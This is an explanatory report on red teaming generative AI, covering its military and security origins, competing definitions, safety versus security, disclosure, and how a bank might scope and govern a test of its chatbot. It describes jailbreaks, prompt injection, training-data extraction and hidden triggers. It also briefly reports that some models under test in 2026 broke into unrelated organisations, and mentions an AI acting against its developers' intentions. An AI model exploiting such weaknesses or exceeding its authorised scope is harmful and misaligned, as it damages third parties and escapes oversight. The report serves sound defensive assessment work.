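# Red teaming generative AI: security methods, independent assessment and crowdsourced testing

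## What red teaming means, in security and in AI

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an adversary to find out how a system fails. Armies were the first to use it, testing their own plans. Computer security specialists then adopted it, and in the last few years developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) have applied it to their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as a recognised pillar of AI risk assessment, but also states that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

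The term "red teaming" gained new meanings as its use spread. A security engineer may take it to mean breaking into a network, while an AI developer is more likely to think of someone typing hostile questions into a chatbot. A company that announces it has red-teamed its product could mean either, and the two exercises find quite different problems.

### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The name came later. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using "red team"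 as early as the 1960s. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says the colour referred to the Soviet enemy, which is hard to reconcile with the Prussian origin.

A red team's job was to "think like the enemy", as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) puts it, and so expose weak points in a plan that its planners had stopped noticing. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers how to challenge assumptions and argue the unpopular side. Much of this work was organised disagreement and involved no attack.

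Computer security borrowed the more combative half of the practice. Majumdar and colleagues write that the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems in the 1980s, and that companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same in the 1990s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group authorised and organised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise, so as to improve the enterprise's defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do. Permission and imitation are both essential, and without permission the exercise would be a break-in. Because the target is the whole enterprise, the team may send deceptive emails to staff or try the back door of the building, often without warning the people whose job is to stop them.

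### What a chatbot looks like to a tester

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. Customers ask it about card fees and overdrafts, and once they log in, it can look up a balance or open a dispute over a payment. The bank rents the underlying language model from a developer, builds its own software around it and writes a policy for the chatbot. Under that policy, the chatbot should help with the bank's products, give no investment advice, and never disclose one customer's data to another.

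The model's developer trained it on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour, so there is no line of code for "no investment advice" that a tester could check. The tester has to send the model prompts and read its replies. Replies to the same prompt can vary, because the software usually picks each next word with some randomness. The chatbot might correctly decline to recommend a fund nineteen times and then recommend one on the twentieth.

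So a single good answer proves very little. If the chance of a bad answer on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a failure occurs once in fifty attempts on average, a tester who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing it. Asking fifty times raises the chance to about 64%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 150 attempts. These figures apply to one question in one wording, and customers will phrase the same question in different ways.

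Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), that this is not new, because ordinary software also behaves unpredictably. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that caused several deaths because its software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order, a kind of error that engineers find hard to reproduce. Repeated trials do predate chatbots, but in most conventional software an answer that changes from one run to the next is a sign of a fault, whereas a language model's answers normally vary.

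The model is also only one part of what the bank put on its website. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. The bank's system has standing instructions that the customer never sees, a connection to the account database, and probably a guard model, which is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs.

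How these parts fit together can matter as much as the parts themselves. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a guard model, when it detected a harmful request, prompted the main model again with added instructions to refuse. The organisers could have set the guard model to insert a guaranteed refusal instead. Their choice left the system more open to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem, because it came from how the two were connected.

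Testing a model is different from testing the system built around it. A developer can send thousands of prompts to the bare model and record how often it produces something harmful. But the bare model has no access to bank balances, so these tests can't show whether a logged-in customer could persuade a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. The tests may also record harmful answers that the system's guard model would catch before any customer read them.

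Majumdar and colleagues want system-level red teaming to begin before the system is built. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement. In the first, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all; a bank, for example, might find that it only needs a better search page. They think most current AI red teaming concentrates on the model and no longer questions the plan, as red teaming used to.

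### Red teaming and its neighbours

The bank has other ways to check its chatbot, and people often confuse them with red teaming.

Vulnerability scanning is the cheapest method. A program checks the bank's servers for known weaknesses, such as an out-of-date component behind the chat window. The scan can run every night, but it will not detect that the chatbot has started recommending shares.

For a penetration test, the bank hires specialists to test a bounded target, such as the chat service and its link to the account database, for two weeks. They look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and report what worked. The bank's staff usually know that the test is happening.

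A red team starts by asking who would want to abuse a system and why. If a fraudster might want to get into other people's accounts through a company's chatbot, the team may extract a detail about a customer from the chatbot and then use it in a phone call to a human agent. A test confined to the chat service would miss this route. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* makes a similar distinction between red teaming, which involves modelling an adversary and mapping vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view, and penetration testing, which involves actively looking for weaknesses in a computer system. In practice the two overlap a good deal, and vendors don't always distinguish between them.

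In a bug bounty, the bank offers to pay outsiders for valid reports of weaknesses. It does not choose who looks or where they look first, which is both an advantage and a drawback. In an audit, the auditor checks the bank against stated criteria, such as whether it tested the chatbot before launch and fixed the problems testers found, and then gives an opinion. The auditor may do this without ever using the chatbot.

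None of these methods can replace the others. In 2023, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, warned that red teaming in the traditional sense should not replace penetration tests, bug bounties or automated scanning.

### Safety and security

Testers also split their work into safety and security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes AI safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and AI security as defending systems against malicious actors. Some cases are easy to classify. It is a mild safety problem if a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee, and a security problem if a thief uses the chatbot to copy the customer database.

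Jailbreaks are harder to classify as safety or security problems. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, safety explicitly covers malicious misuse, while security means resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of source code. Under those definitions, a user who talks the bank's chatbot into writing abuse has exposed a safety failure. NIST, as quoted by Spring and Bawa, defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm a system, and safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Under NIST's definitions, the same jailbreak looks more like a security matter because it is intentional, or arguably like neither, since abusive text endangers nobody's life or property. A bank with separate safety and security teams should decide in advance which one handles jailbreaks.

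### How the meaning shifted

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how people might abuse AI, still uses "red team" in the older sense. It describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who plan and carry out attacks on that organisation's systems and practices. The report leaves open the question of what skills someone would need to undermine an AI system.

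By 2023, AI red teaming was popularly understood as typing prompts into a language model. That August, the White House co-hosted a "Generative AI Red Team" competition at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. They tried, for instance, to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET afterwards questioned this usage, noting that trying out prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to what a cyber red team does. It leaves out AI systems that do not take language as input, as well as attackers who steal the model, tamper with its training data, or pull private data out through a connected tool. Some companies used the term more broadly at the time. Google's published account of its red teaming, for example, included attempts to copy a model and to plant hidden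 triggers in one.

CSET returned to DEF CON the next year to see whether people had come to agree on what the term meant. CSET (2024) reported that they had partly settled on the narrow sense, with "AI red-teaming" becoming shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt. Attacks on the model itself and the software around it implicitly belonged to another category, although most attendees with a security background still associated the phrase with breaking into networks. This evidence comes from talks and conversations at one conference, which had its own prompting exercise on the programme, and not from a survey. Still, CSET's conclusion that the two kinds of test need different expertise and cannot replace each other seems sound.

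The aims of red teaming broadened as its method narrowed. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red teaming as structured testing of an AI system for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and with the developers taking part. It added that dedicated teams "most often" do this work using adversarial methods, and listed problems they might find, from discriminatory outputs to unforeseen behaviour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that "most often" makes the adversarial role optional. The definition also covers problems unrelated to security.

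The order is no longer in force, but the first sentence of its definition is still in official use. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats that sentence word for word but drops the second, which contained the only mention of adversarial methods. Read literally, the current definition would cover a bank clerk who checks two hundred of the chatbot's fee quotes against the price list. That is a good test, but it has very little in common with the work of what the same glossary calls a "red team", whose whole job is to emulate an adversary.

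Other official definitions differ. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation, which would exclude a developer's in-house team. Bengio and colleagues require only dedicated people who search systematically for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and add that in AI this often means searching for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises the "overly broad sense" the term has acquired as automated attacks become hard to distinguish from ordinary safety benchmarking. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes narrowing the term by treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, but this remains disputed. While the definition is unsettled, a customer who is told that a system was red-teamed learns little without also knowing who tested it, which part they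 tested and what sort of adversary they played.

### Harm without an attacker

Some of the broadening is justified because AI systems can do harm even when nobody attacks them. In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. McGregor and colleagues point to two incidents that don't fit this definition, both from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm. In each, lawyers trusted a language model's output and filed court briefs citing case law that the model had made up, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court.

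A penetration test of that software could have found no vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" for cases like these, meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. A slightly wider definition, which also suits whole systems, is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate its stated or implied policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. If the bank's chatbot invents a fee waiver and an honest customer relies on it, that is a flaw. It is also a vulnerability if a dishonest customer can trigger it deliberately and collect the money.

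Looking for flaws of this kind can still count as red teaming, because the tester is trying to make the system fail, even if no attacker is involved when the flaw later harms someone. But the tester needs a standard to judge the failure against, and McGregor and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a system violated its design intent if its makers never stated one. They also ask whether the invented cases reflected a known error rate, and so were unfortunate but expected, or a deeper problem that called for disclosure. The bank would face the same question. A chatbot that misquotes one fee in a thousand, at random, may be performing as documented, but one that misquotes the fee for every joint account is not. A tester who asked about joint accounts only once could easily mistake that systematic fault for a random error.

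## Which security practices carry over to AI models

Most banks already pay people to try to break into their networks. A bank that adds a chatbot has to decide whether the same people should test it or whether it needs a new team with different methods. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, published in September 2025, Anusha Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, not a separate profession. On that view, the bank should train either its network testers or its model testers to understand both networks and models.

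Their main evidence is a literature review that several of them also wrote. It covers 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and records which stages of an engagement each paper reported. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms in advance, scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

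The gap is probably smaller than those zeros suggest. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak usually has no client to agree terms with, and a company that hires a red team rarely publishes the contract. Practice was also ahead of the literature in at least one place. Spring and Bawa wrote in November 2024 that CISA's red teaming services already covered AI systems, and that partners had begun asking the agency for penetration tests of language models. So the review is good evidence that two research communities work separately, but weaker evidence of what commercial testers do.

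### Agreement, reconnaissance and analysis

At the start of a cyber engagement, the client and the red team agree on the goals, the threat model (who might attack, with what means and why) and the rules of engagement, which are the written terms on what testers may touch. All of this carries over to a chatbot, but CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* found few established standards to follow. The bank also has to deal with the model's developer, because it rents the model and cannot give testers permission to attack the developer's servers. Sinha and colleagues would add two items to the agreement: an estimate of each AI component's value to the business and how likely it is to be attacked, and protection for the testers. Unlike most network testers, they may spend days reading disturbing text and may need support afterwards.

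In reconnaissance, the team gathers information about the target, such as its servers and software versions. An AI team that skips this stage can miss ordinary security holes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's red team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, in an AI application for processing video. It allowed an attacker to make the application's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The flaw was unrelated to the model, and a routine scan could have found it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's own account, includes among its eight lessons that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones.

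The model itself is harder to map, because testers can observe little except its replies. The same is true of some conventional software, such as a commercial service whose code outsiders can't read.

Vulnerability analysis changes the most. With ordinary software, an analyst can look for isolated mistakes, such as a form that accepts unchecked input or a setting that gives everyone access to a private folder. A model's failures, however, may come from particular training data whose effect only appears much later, and engineers often can't explain why a given failure happened.

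Testers can keep this stage's way of setting priorities. A cyber red team has limited time, so it focuses on the weaknesses a real attacker would most likely use. Sinha and colleagues complain that jailbreak researchers often pursue small gains in attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour under stated conditions) without asking whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. For the bank, finding one way to access another customer's balance matters more than finding many ways to make the chatbot swear.

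### Exploitation, report, fix and retest

AI red teams have the most to teach about exploitation. They know how to vary a prompt, repeat it and adapt to the replies, but they use a narrow range of attacks. According to the security vendor Adversa AI's summary of the review *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, 93 of 99 AI papers looked only at direct prompt attacks.

AI red teams also have less mature tools than cyber teams. Cyber teams share large, well-maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, and use them to deal with the easy problems before looking for difficult ones. Sinha and colleagues describe open-source AI tools as mostly research code that nobody maintains regularly and that doesn't cover the software around the model. They want toolmakers to build in logging and reproducibility so that a second team can repeat the first team's work.

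At the report stage, a cyber red team demonstrates the vulnerability, makes a fair case for how serious it is, and works with the client on a remedy. AI exercises often have no settled routine for this. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red teaming, calls on them to decide in advance who will report, disclose and mitigate what testers find. By Adversa AI's count, only 8 of the 99 AI papers report responsible disclosure.

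Poor coordination can put other companies' users at risk. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

A small change to the code often fixes a conventional fault, but the bank has no code to change inside its rented model. It can rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions, adjust the guard model, cut the chatbot's access to data or ask the developer to retrain the model, but none of these is certain to remove the weakness.

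That also makes retesting harder. After a software fix, a tester repeats the attack and usually learns at once whether the fix worked. But if the bank's fix cuts failures from one reply in ten to one in fifty, thirty retests will show no failures about 55% of the time, and the team may report the problem as solved when it has only become rarer.

Retesting also has to check whether the fix has caused problems elsewhere. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give an example in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. This was usually attributed to a hidden mitigation that added words about diversity to users' prompts so that, for instance, pictures of chief executives would not all show white men.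 A retest that used only prompts about chief executives would not have revealed the problem with the soldiers.

### The argument from ordinary software

CISA's case for building on existing practice is broader than Carnegie Mellon's because it covers all software testing, not only red teaming. Spring and Bawa place AI red teaming within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a framework engineers have used on software for more than four decades. They reject three supposed differences between AI and other software.

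They argue that safety was a concern for software developers before AI, and cite the Therac-25 deaths. They also argue that other software must cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Software that helps a car brake, for example, has to work when a pedestrian appears unexpectedly, the road is slippery or the driver is too close to the car in front, so engineers estimate how likely such events are and choose a safety margin to match.

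The remaining difference is unpredictability. Spring and Bawa point to a 2021 fault in NGINX, a popular web server, where changing as little as one byte of incoming data could give an attacker control of the machine. That is a fair parallel to a chatbot that behaves well until someone rewords the question. Their appeal to Rice's theorem is less persuasive. The theorem states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. Engineers can still prove useful properties of particular programs, but they have had far less success with large language models.

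Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs new tools and benchmarks, but they oppose a parallel testing organisation, which would take a company time and money to reach much the same ends. The bank could accept this modest claim and still hire people who know how language models fail.

### The case for a separate discipline

People who want a separate discipline argue that harms from AI models are harder to judge than security breaches. A tester can tell whether an intruder got into a bank's customer database. But when a customer tells the bank's chatbot that he is desperate about his debts, whether the reply harms him depends on what he needed to hear, and a specialist in network intrusion has no training to judge that. The chatbot may also fail in only some conversations, so a single demonstration, which is normally enough to convince a software vendor, shows little about how serious the failure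 is.

Existing channels for reporting vulnerabilities may not suit flaws in AI models. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), an earlier version of Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's paper on flaws, describes the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or addressing them. This has led to proposals for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for bug bounties with their own rules. Some critics add that borrowing a structure from cybersecurity while AI is changing fast could make the wrong habits hard to change. In *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (2024), Bajema calls for a range of strategies for the most advanced models, not just a tool "recycled from cybersecurity".

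Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will take the easiest way in, whether the problem is in the AI or the software. They add that parts that are safe on their own can combine into an unsafe system, so someone has to test the whole system. Both points are convincing about attackers, but they don't address the worry about the customer in debt, who wasn't attacking anyone.

Proponents of cyber red teaming themselves advise bringing in psychologists and sociologists for social harms, and chemists and virologists for weapons risks. A cyber red team that followed this advice would look a lot like the mixed team its critics want. Much of the remaining dispute is about who leads the work and who receives the reports. The FLARE-AI website already offers a compromise on reporting. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes the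 site as modelled on software vulnerability reporting. Its form accepts flaws and incidents as well as vulnerabilities, and can send reports to developers, government agencies or incident databases.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, which is perhaps the most serious objection to treating models like other software. For example, researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier misread it, but they have made little progress on preventing this.

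Sinha and colleagues point to two computer security problems for which the industry found no general cure. The first is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. These processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead, and the traces of that work can reveal secrets. The second is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, largely without verifying them. Too much of the internet depends on BGP for anyone to replace it. In both cases, engineers patch particular exploits where they can, make attacks harder and put several layers of defence around the weak part.

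A bank can assume that someone will eventually get its chatbot to break its rules. If the account software checks who is logged in before it releases a balance, a customer who manipulates the chatbot can still see only their own balance. Engineers use this approach to build secure systems from insecure components, and it may be the most useful security practice for the bank to adopt.

Safeguards around a model work less well when the harm is in the model's words. Restricting access to the database will not stop a chatbot from inventing a fee waiver. A guard model may catch some inventions, but it can fail too. The comparison with Spectre is also limited, because engineers understand how Spectre works and can reason about which programs it threatens, but often can't explain why one wording succeeds against a language model and another fails. And if the developer has published the model's weights,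 it can't recall the downloaded copies to repair them.

Ordinary software teams also leave many faults unpatched, but usually because they have decided that a patch isn't worth the effort, whereas the bank may have no patch available. In August 2026, a CISA official, Cerkovnik, told security leaders to prepare their superiors for the idea that "not patching something, ever, is an option", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'*. She was talking about priorities, since teams cannot treat every vulnerability the same way.

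### Classes of weakness and single instances

Security specialists keep two catalogues that people outside the field often confuse. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, such as failing to check input, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific vulnerabilities in particular products. An administrator can look up the NGINX fault by its number, CVE-2021-23017, see which versions it affects and install the fix. A CWE entry has no fix to install because it describes a type of mistake that programmers will keep making.

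Sinha and colleagues suggest the same split for AI weaknesses that nobody can patch, with the general weakness treated as a class and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, is a sensible class because a language model may stay open to it for years while engineers block specific attacks one after another.

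Individual instances of a weakness are harder to number. Suppose a tester finds a sentence that makes the bank's chatbot ignore its policy. Giving that sentence an identifying number would achieve little, since another wording may work just as well. Giving one to the underlying model would flag every product built on it, including those where the weakness can do no damage.

According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, individual AI models usually should not receive CVE numbers, because CVE policy requires a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CVE working group drafting AI guidance for companies similarly thought that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. OpenAI (2025) uses the same three guarantees as criteria when it assigns CVE numbers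 to technical security vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was still unclear whether the list captured AI vulnerabilities adequately.

So the split fits models when the instance is a product. If one version of a bank's chatbot shows a customer another customer's balance, someone can fix that flaw and then check the fix, and the flaw plainly breaks confidentiality. A chatbot that gives investment advice against the bank's policy is much harder to classify, because no data has leaked and the service is still running.

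### Unclear standards and absent attackers

Even a written policy can leave testers unsure what counts as a failure. The bank forbids investment advice, but if a customer asks whether bonds are safer than shares and the chatbot explains how each has performed, one tester might call that advice and another general information. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes the same difficulty at DEF CON in 2024, where judges worked through the weekend assessing every submitted report by hand. CSET found that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective, and that automated tools can't choose which failures to look for.

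The bank can remove much of this doubt by writing a better policy with examples of permitted and forbidden answers. A developer whose model serves banks, schools and hospitals has a harder job, because the right answer in one place may be wrong in another. More testing will not remove the "uncertainty with what we desire to begin with" that one responsible-AI specialist told Singh and colleagues causes the debates.

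The comparison with cyber red teaming is also weaker for failures that involve no attacker. If a chatbot invents a fee waiver and an honest customer believes it, there is no adversary to include in a threat model. The closest case that Sinha and colleagues consider is an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, which they liken to a disloyal employee, but that description doesn't fit the chatbot either.

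The braking software in CISA's argument is a better guide. Its designers plan for hazards that involve no attacker, such as wet roads and careless drivers, and the bank could plan in the same way for customers who are confused, in a hurry or writing in a second language. On this point, the broad claim that AI should build on software testing is stronger than the narrower claim about cyber red teaming.

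### Who else should take part

Singh and colleagues think the usual exercise leaves out too many people and questions. They interviewed 26 people, observed three public red teaming events, and found that most exercises follow the same four steps: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results to reduce the misbehaviour and test future models. The testers mostly type prompts or run programs that generate them.

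Singh and colleagues value this work but want testers also to examine the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it. They cite research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which scholars looked for causes in everyday routines as well as faulty parts. At the bank, testers might ask why the team that updates the fees never tells the team that maintains the chatbot. Prompting the chatbot would not reveal this, even if it were the reason for the wrong fee quotes.

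They also complain that members of the public usually become involved only after a system has been built, and can then look for faults but have no say in what the company should build. An organiser of one public competition told them that safety "needs to be defined continuously by a broad range of people". They cite AIDS activists in the United States as a precedent for deeper involvement, since those activists influenced government-sponsored research on the disease despite having no scientific training.

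Interviews and observation can't establish whether public involvement finds flaws that specialists would miss, or how much it costs to find them. The stronger argument for involving the public is that they can help set the standard for judging the model's answers. Customers with joint accounts know how a wrong answer about those accounts would harm them, and the bank could ask them before it writes its policy, though they will not all agree. The Gemini images, for example, divided people who wanted the model to avoid repeating old biases from people who thought it was falsifying history. Singh and colleagues prefer to make such conflicts explicit, but the bank will still have to choose whose view goes into the policy.

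## Setting the scope, the threat model and the rules of engagement

Once the bank has a policy for its chatbot, it can plan the test. It has to decide which version to test, which harms and adversaries to consider, how much the testers can see, how long they have, what counts as success, who gets the results and which findings would delay the launch. These decisions make up the scope and the threat model. The rules of engagement limit what the testers may do. AI companies have often left these terms vague, and in 2026 several models under test broke into organisations unconnected with the tests.

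### Six published exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, collects public reports on six exercises. Five were developers' tests of their own systems: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two early versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the 2023 competition at DEF CON. The cases are a useful record of how leading developers set up their tests when the practice was new, although the systems are now several generations old and six cases from company reports and news stories can't represent a whole industry.

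A few exercises, such as Anthropic's investigation of national security risks, had a specific goal. More often, organisers asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour and left them to decide what that meant. The organisers hoped a broad brief would lead testers to try many different things, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a model.

In one exercise, testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A long list of successful attacks may therefore reflect only one kind of harm. Crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and those at the live event could complete only one, whereas two of the developers described six or seven months of testing before release. Harms that take longer to provoke may have gone untested in the crowdsourced tests.

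Stricter instructions would not fully solve this, because testers told exactly what to look for are less likely to find a problem the organisers never considered. Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises gave a large crowd both an open brief and plenty of time.

The companies also had no shared standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, including one whose full set of 38,961 attacks was released. None of the reports gave the complete cost. Customers need to know which important risks the testers knowingly left out so that they can judge whether a test is relevant to them. Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, since a published attack can help an attacker, but they could disclose these omissions without publishing any attacks.

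Every exercise found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led a company to decide against releasing its model. The companies may have fixed the problems first, but they published so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell. Feffer and colleagues also see a conflict of interest. A company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it.

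### Security theater and the question bank

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* levels this charge at companies and policymakers that offer red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety when nobody has agreed on what it involves. Even companies with experience of red teaming asked NIST for more concrete guidance. A company can reassure a regulator by announcing that it has red-teamed a model, without revealing the problems or the fixes. Feffer and colleagues still think red teaming is necessary, and they accept that companies may do better work in private than they disclose.

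The evidence, six public reports, supports this complaint about disclosure better than any claim about the quality of the tests. Outsiders can't tell from these reports whether a test was careful or careless, so they can't tell how many tests were careless.

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by the kind of harm they studied. They call a harm a "dissentive risk" if people may disagree about its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech. A "consentive risk" is one that people agree on whatever the context, such as leaking private information. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues worry that researchers put too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some settings and too little into behaviour that is never acceptable.

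Their answer to the lack of structure is a question bank, which organisers work through before, during and after a test. The questions before the test ask:

- which version of the model the team will test, and which safeguards are in place;
- what the threat model is, and why this weakness has priority over others;
- how much risk is acceptable;
- how the organisers will judge success, and whether someone else could reproduce the test;
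- who is on the team, and what its blind spots might be.

The questions about the test itself cover time, computing power, instructions, access and methods, including whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary. Afterwards, organisers record what the test cost, whether it met its criteria, who can read the report, who will fix the problems and how to tell whether the fixes worked. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a summary of a workshop where one of the authors presented the questions, adds two useful ones: whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system, and who can verify the report.

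Feffer and colleagues offer the question bank as a starting point and leave its evaluation to later work, so there was no evidence at that stage that it improves a test. A company could answer every question and still choose easy harms to test, but people reading its answers would be able to see that choice.

### A scope for the bank's chatbot

The first question, about the version, is hard for the bank because the developer may update the rented model at any time. The testers could then spend their second week on a different model from the one they tested in the first, so the bank should ask the developer to keep the version fixed during the test. The guard model should stay on for most of the test, though repeating some attempts without it will show how much the bank depends on it.

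The bank must then decide how capable an adversary to assume. The papers in the survey differ widely, with some assuming an attacker who can only send prompts and others one who can tamper with the model's training data. The bank's most likely adversary is a fraudster with an ordinary account, who can't touch the training data but can spend weeks on an attack if it would be profitable. A half-hour test session would be too short to simulate that kind of attack well.

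The testers can make up some of the difference if they know more than the fraudster does. With the chatbot's standing instructions in front of them, they won't have to spend days guessing what those instructions say. (How much access outside assessors should have to a developer's model is a larger dispute, which a later section covers.)

"No failures found" is a bad measure of a test's success because a lazy team could easily achieve it. A better measure is whether the testers spent the planned time on each harm and recorded what they didn't try. The question bank includes a question about how much risk is acceptable, but not about what should happen if the test reveals more than that. That should be settled before testing starts, while nobody is under pressure to explain away an awkward result. The person who decides should not be responsible for meeting the launch date.

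The bank's one-page scope might look like this:

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| What are we testing? | The complete chatbot planned for launch: the rented model, standing instructions, guard model and account link. The developer will keep the model version fixed. We will use a separate copy of the service with invented customers. |
| What is outside the test? | The developer's servers, the live bank, real customers and branch staff. |
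| Which harms matter most? | First, a customer sees or changes someone else's account. Second, the chatbot promises money or terms that the bank doesn't offer. Third, it gives investment advice. |
| Who might cause them? | A patient fraudster with one ordinary account and no help from inside the bank. Also an honest customer who is confused, in a hurry or writing in a second language. |
| What can testers see? | Everything a logged-in customer sees, plus the standing instructions and the written policy. |
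| How long do they have? | Two testers for three weeks, or 240 hours: 100 on account data, 60 on false promises, 40 on investment advice and 40 on anything they choose. |
| What counts as a failure? | Any reply or action that breaks the written policy. Testers record every attempt, including those that didn't work. |
| What counts as a successful test? | Testers use the planned hours, another team could repeat their work, and the report lists what they left out. |
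| Who gets the results? | The product team hears about serious failures the same day. The head of risk gets the full report, and the developer gets any findings about its model. |
| What delays the launch? | One view of, or change to, another customer's data, or one invented fee waiver in 300 scripted conversations. The head of risk decides when the launch can go ahead. |
| What happens next? | The product team names a person to fix each failure, and the testers return to check the fix. |

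The choice of 300 conversations depends on how much risk the bank accepts. If the chatbot invented a waiver in 1% of such conversations, 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. The bank would need roughly 3,000 attempts to have the same chance if the rate were 0.1%.

The 40 free hours are a compromise between a strict brief and an open one. Without them, the testers would probably miss any harm the bank left off its list.

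### The rules of engagement, clause by clause

The question bank deals mostly with what a test can find out and much less with the damage a test can do, which the rules of engagement have to cover. The rules must also cover any AI agent the testers use, meaning a model that can take actions such as running programs or opening web pages. Because an agent can't sign a contract, the testers have to build its limits into the computers it runs on.

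The first step is to get written authorisation, in a letter that names the testers, the dates, the systems and the person at the bank with the authority to approve the test. The bank also needs written consent from the model's developer and from any company that hosts the chatbot. Researchers who test without an invitation are in a different legal position, which a later section covers.

The clause on permitted targets lists exact network addresses and account numbers, and forbids testing anything else. A company name is not precise enough because two organisations may share it. The clause also lists permitted actions. For example, the bank's testers may read and change the invented accounts, but may not flood the service with traffic to see if it fails.

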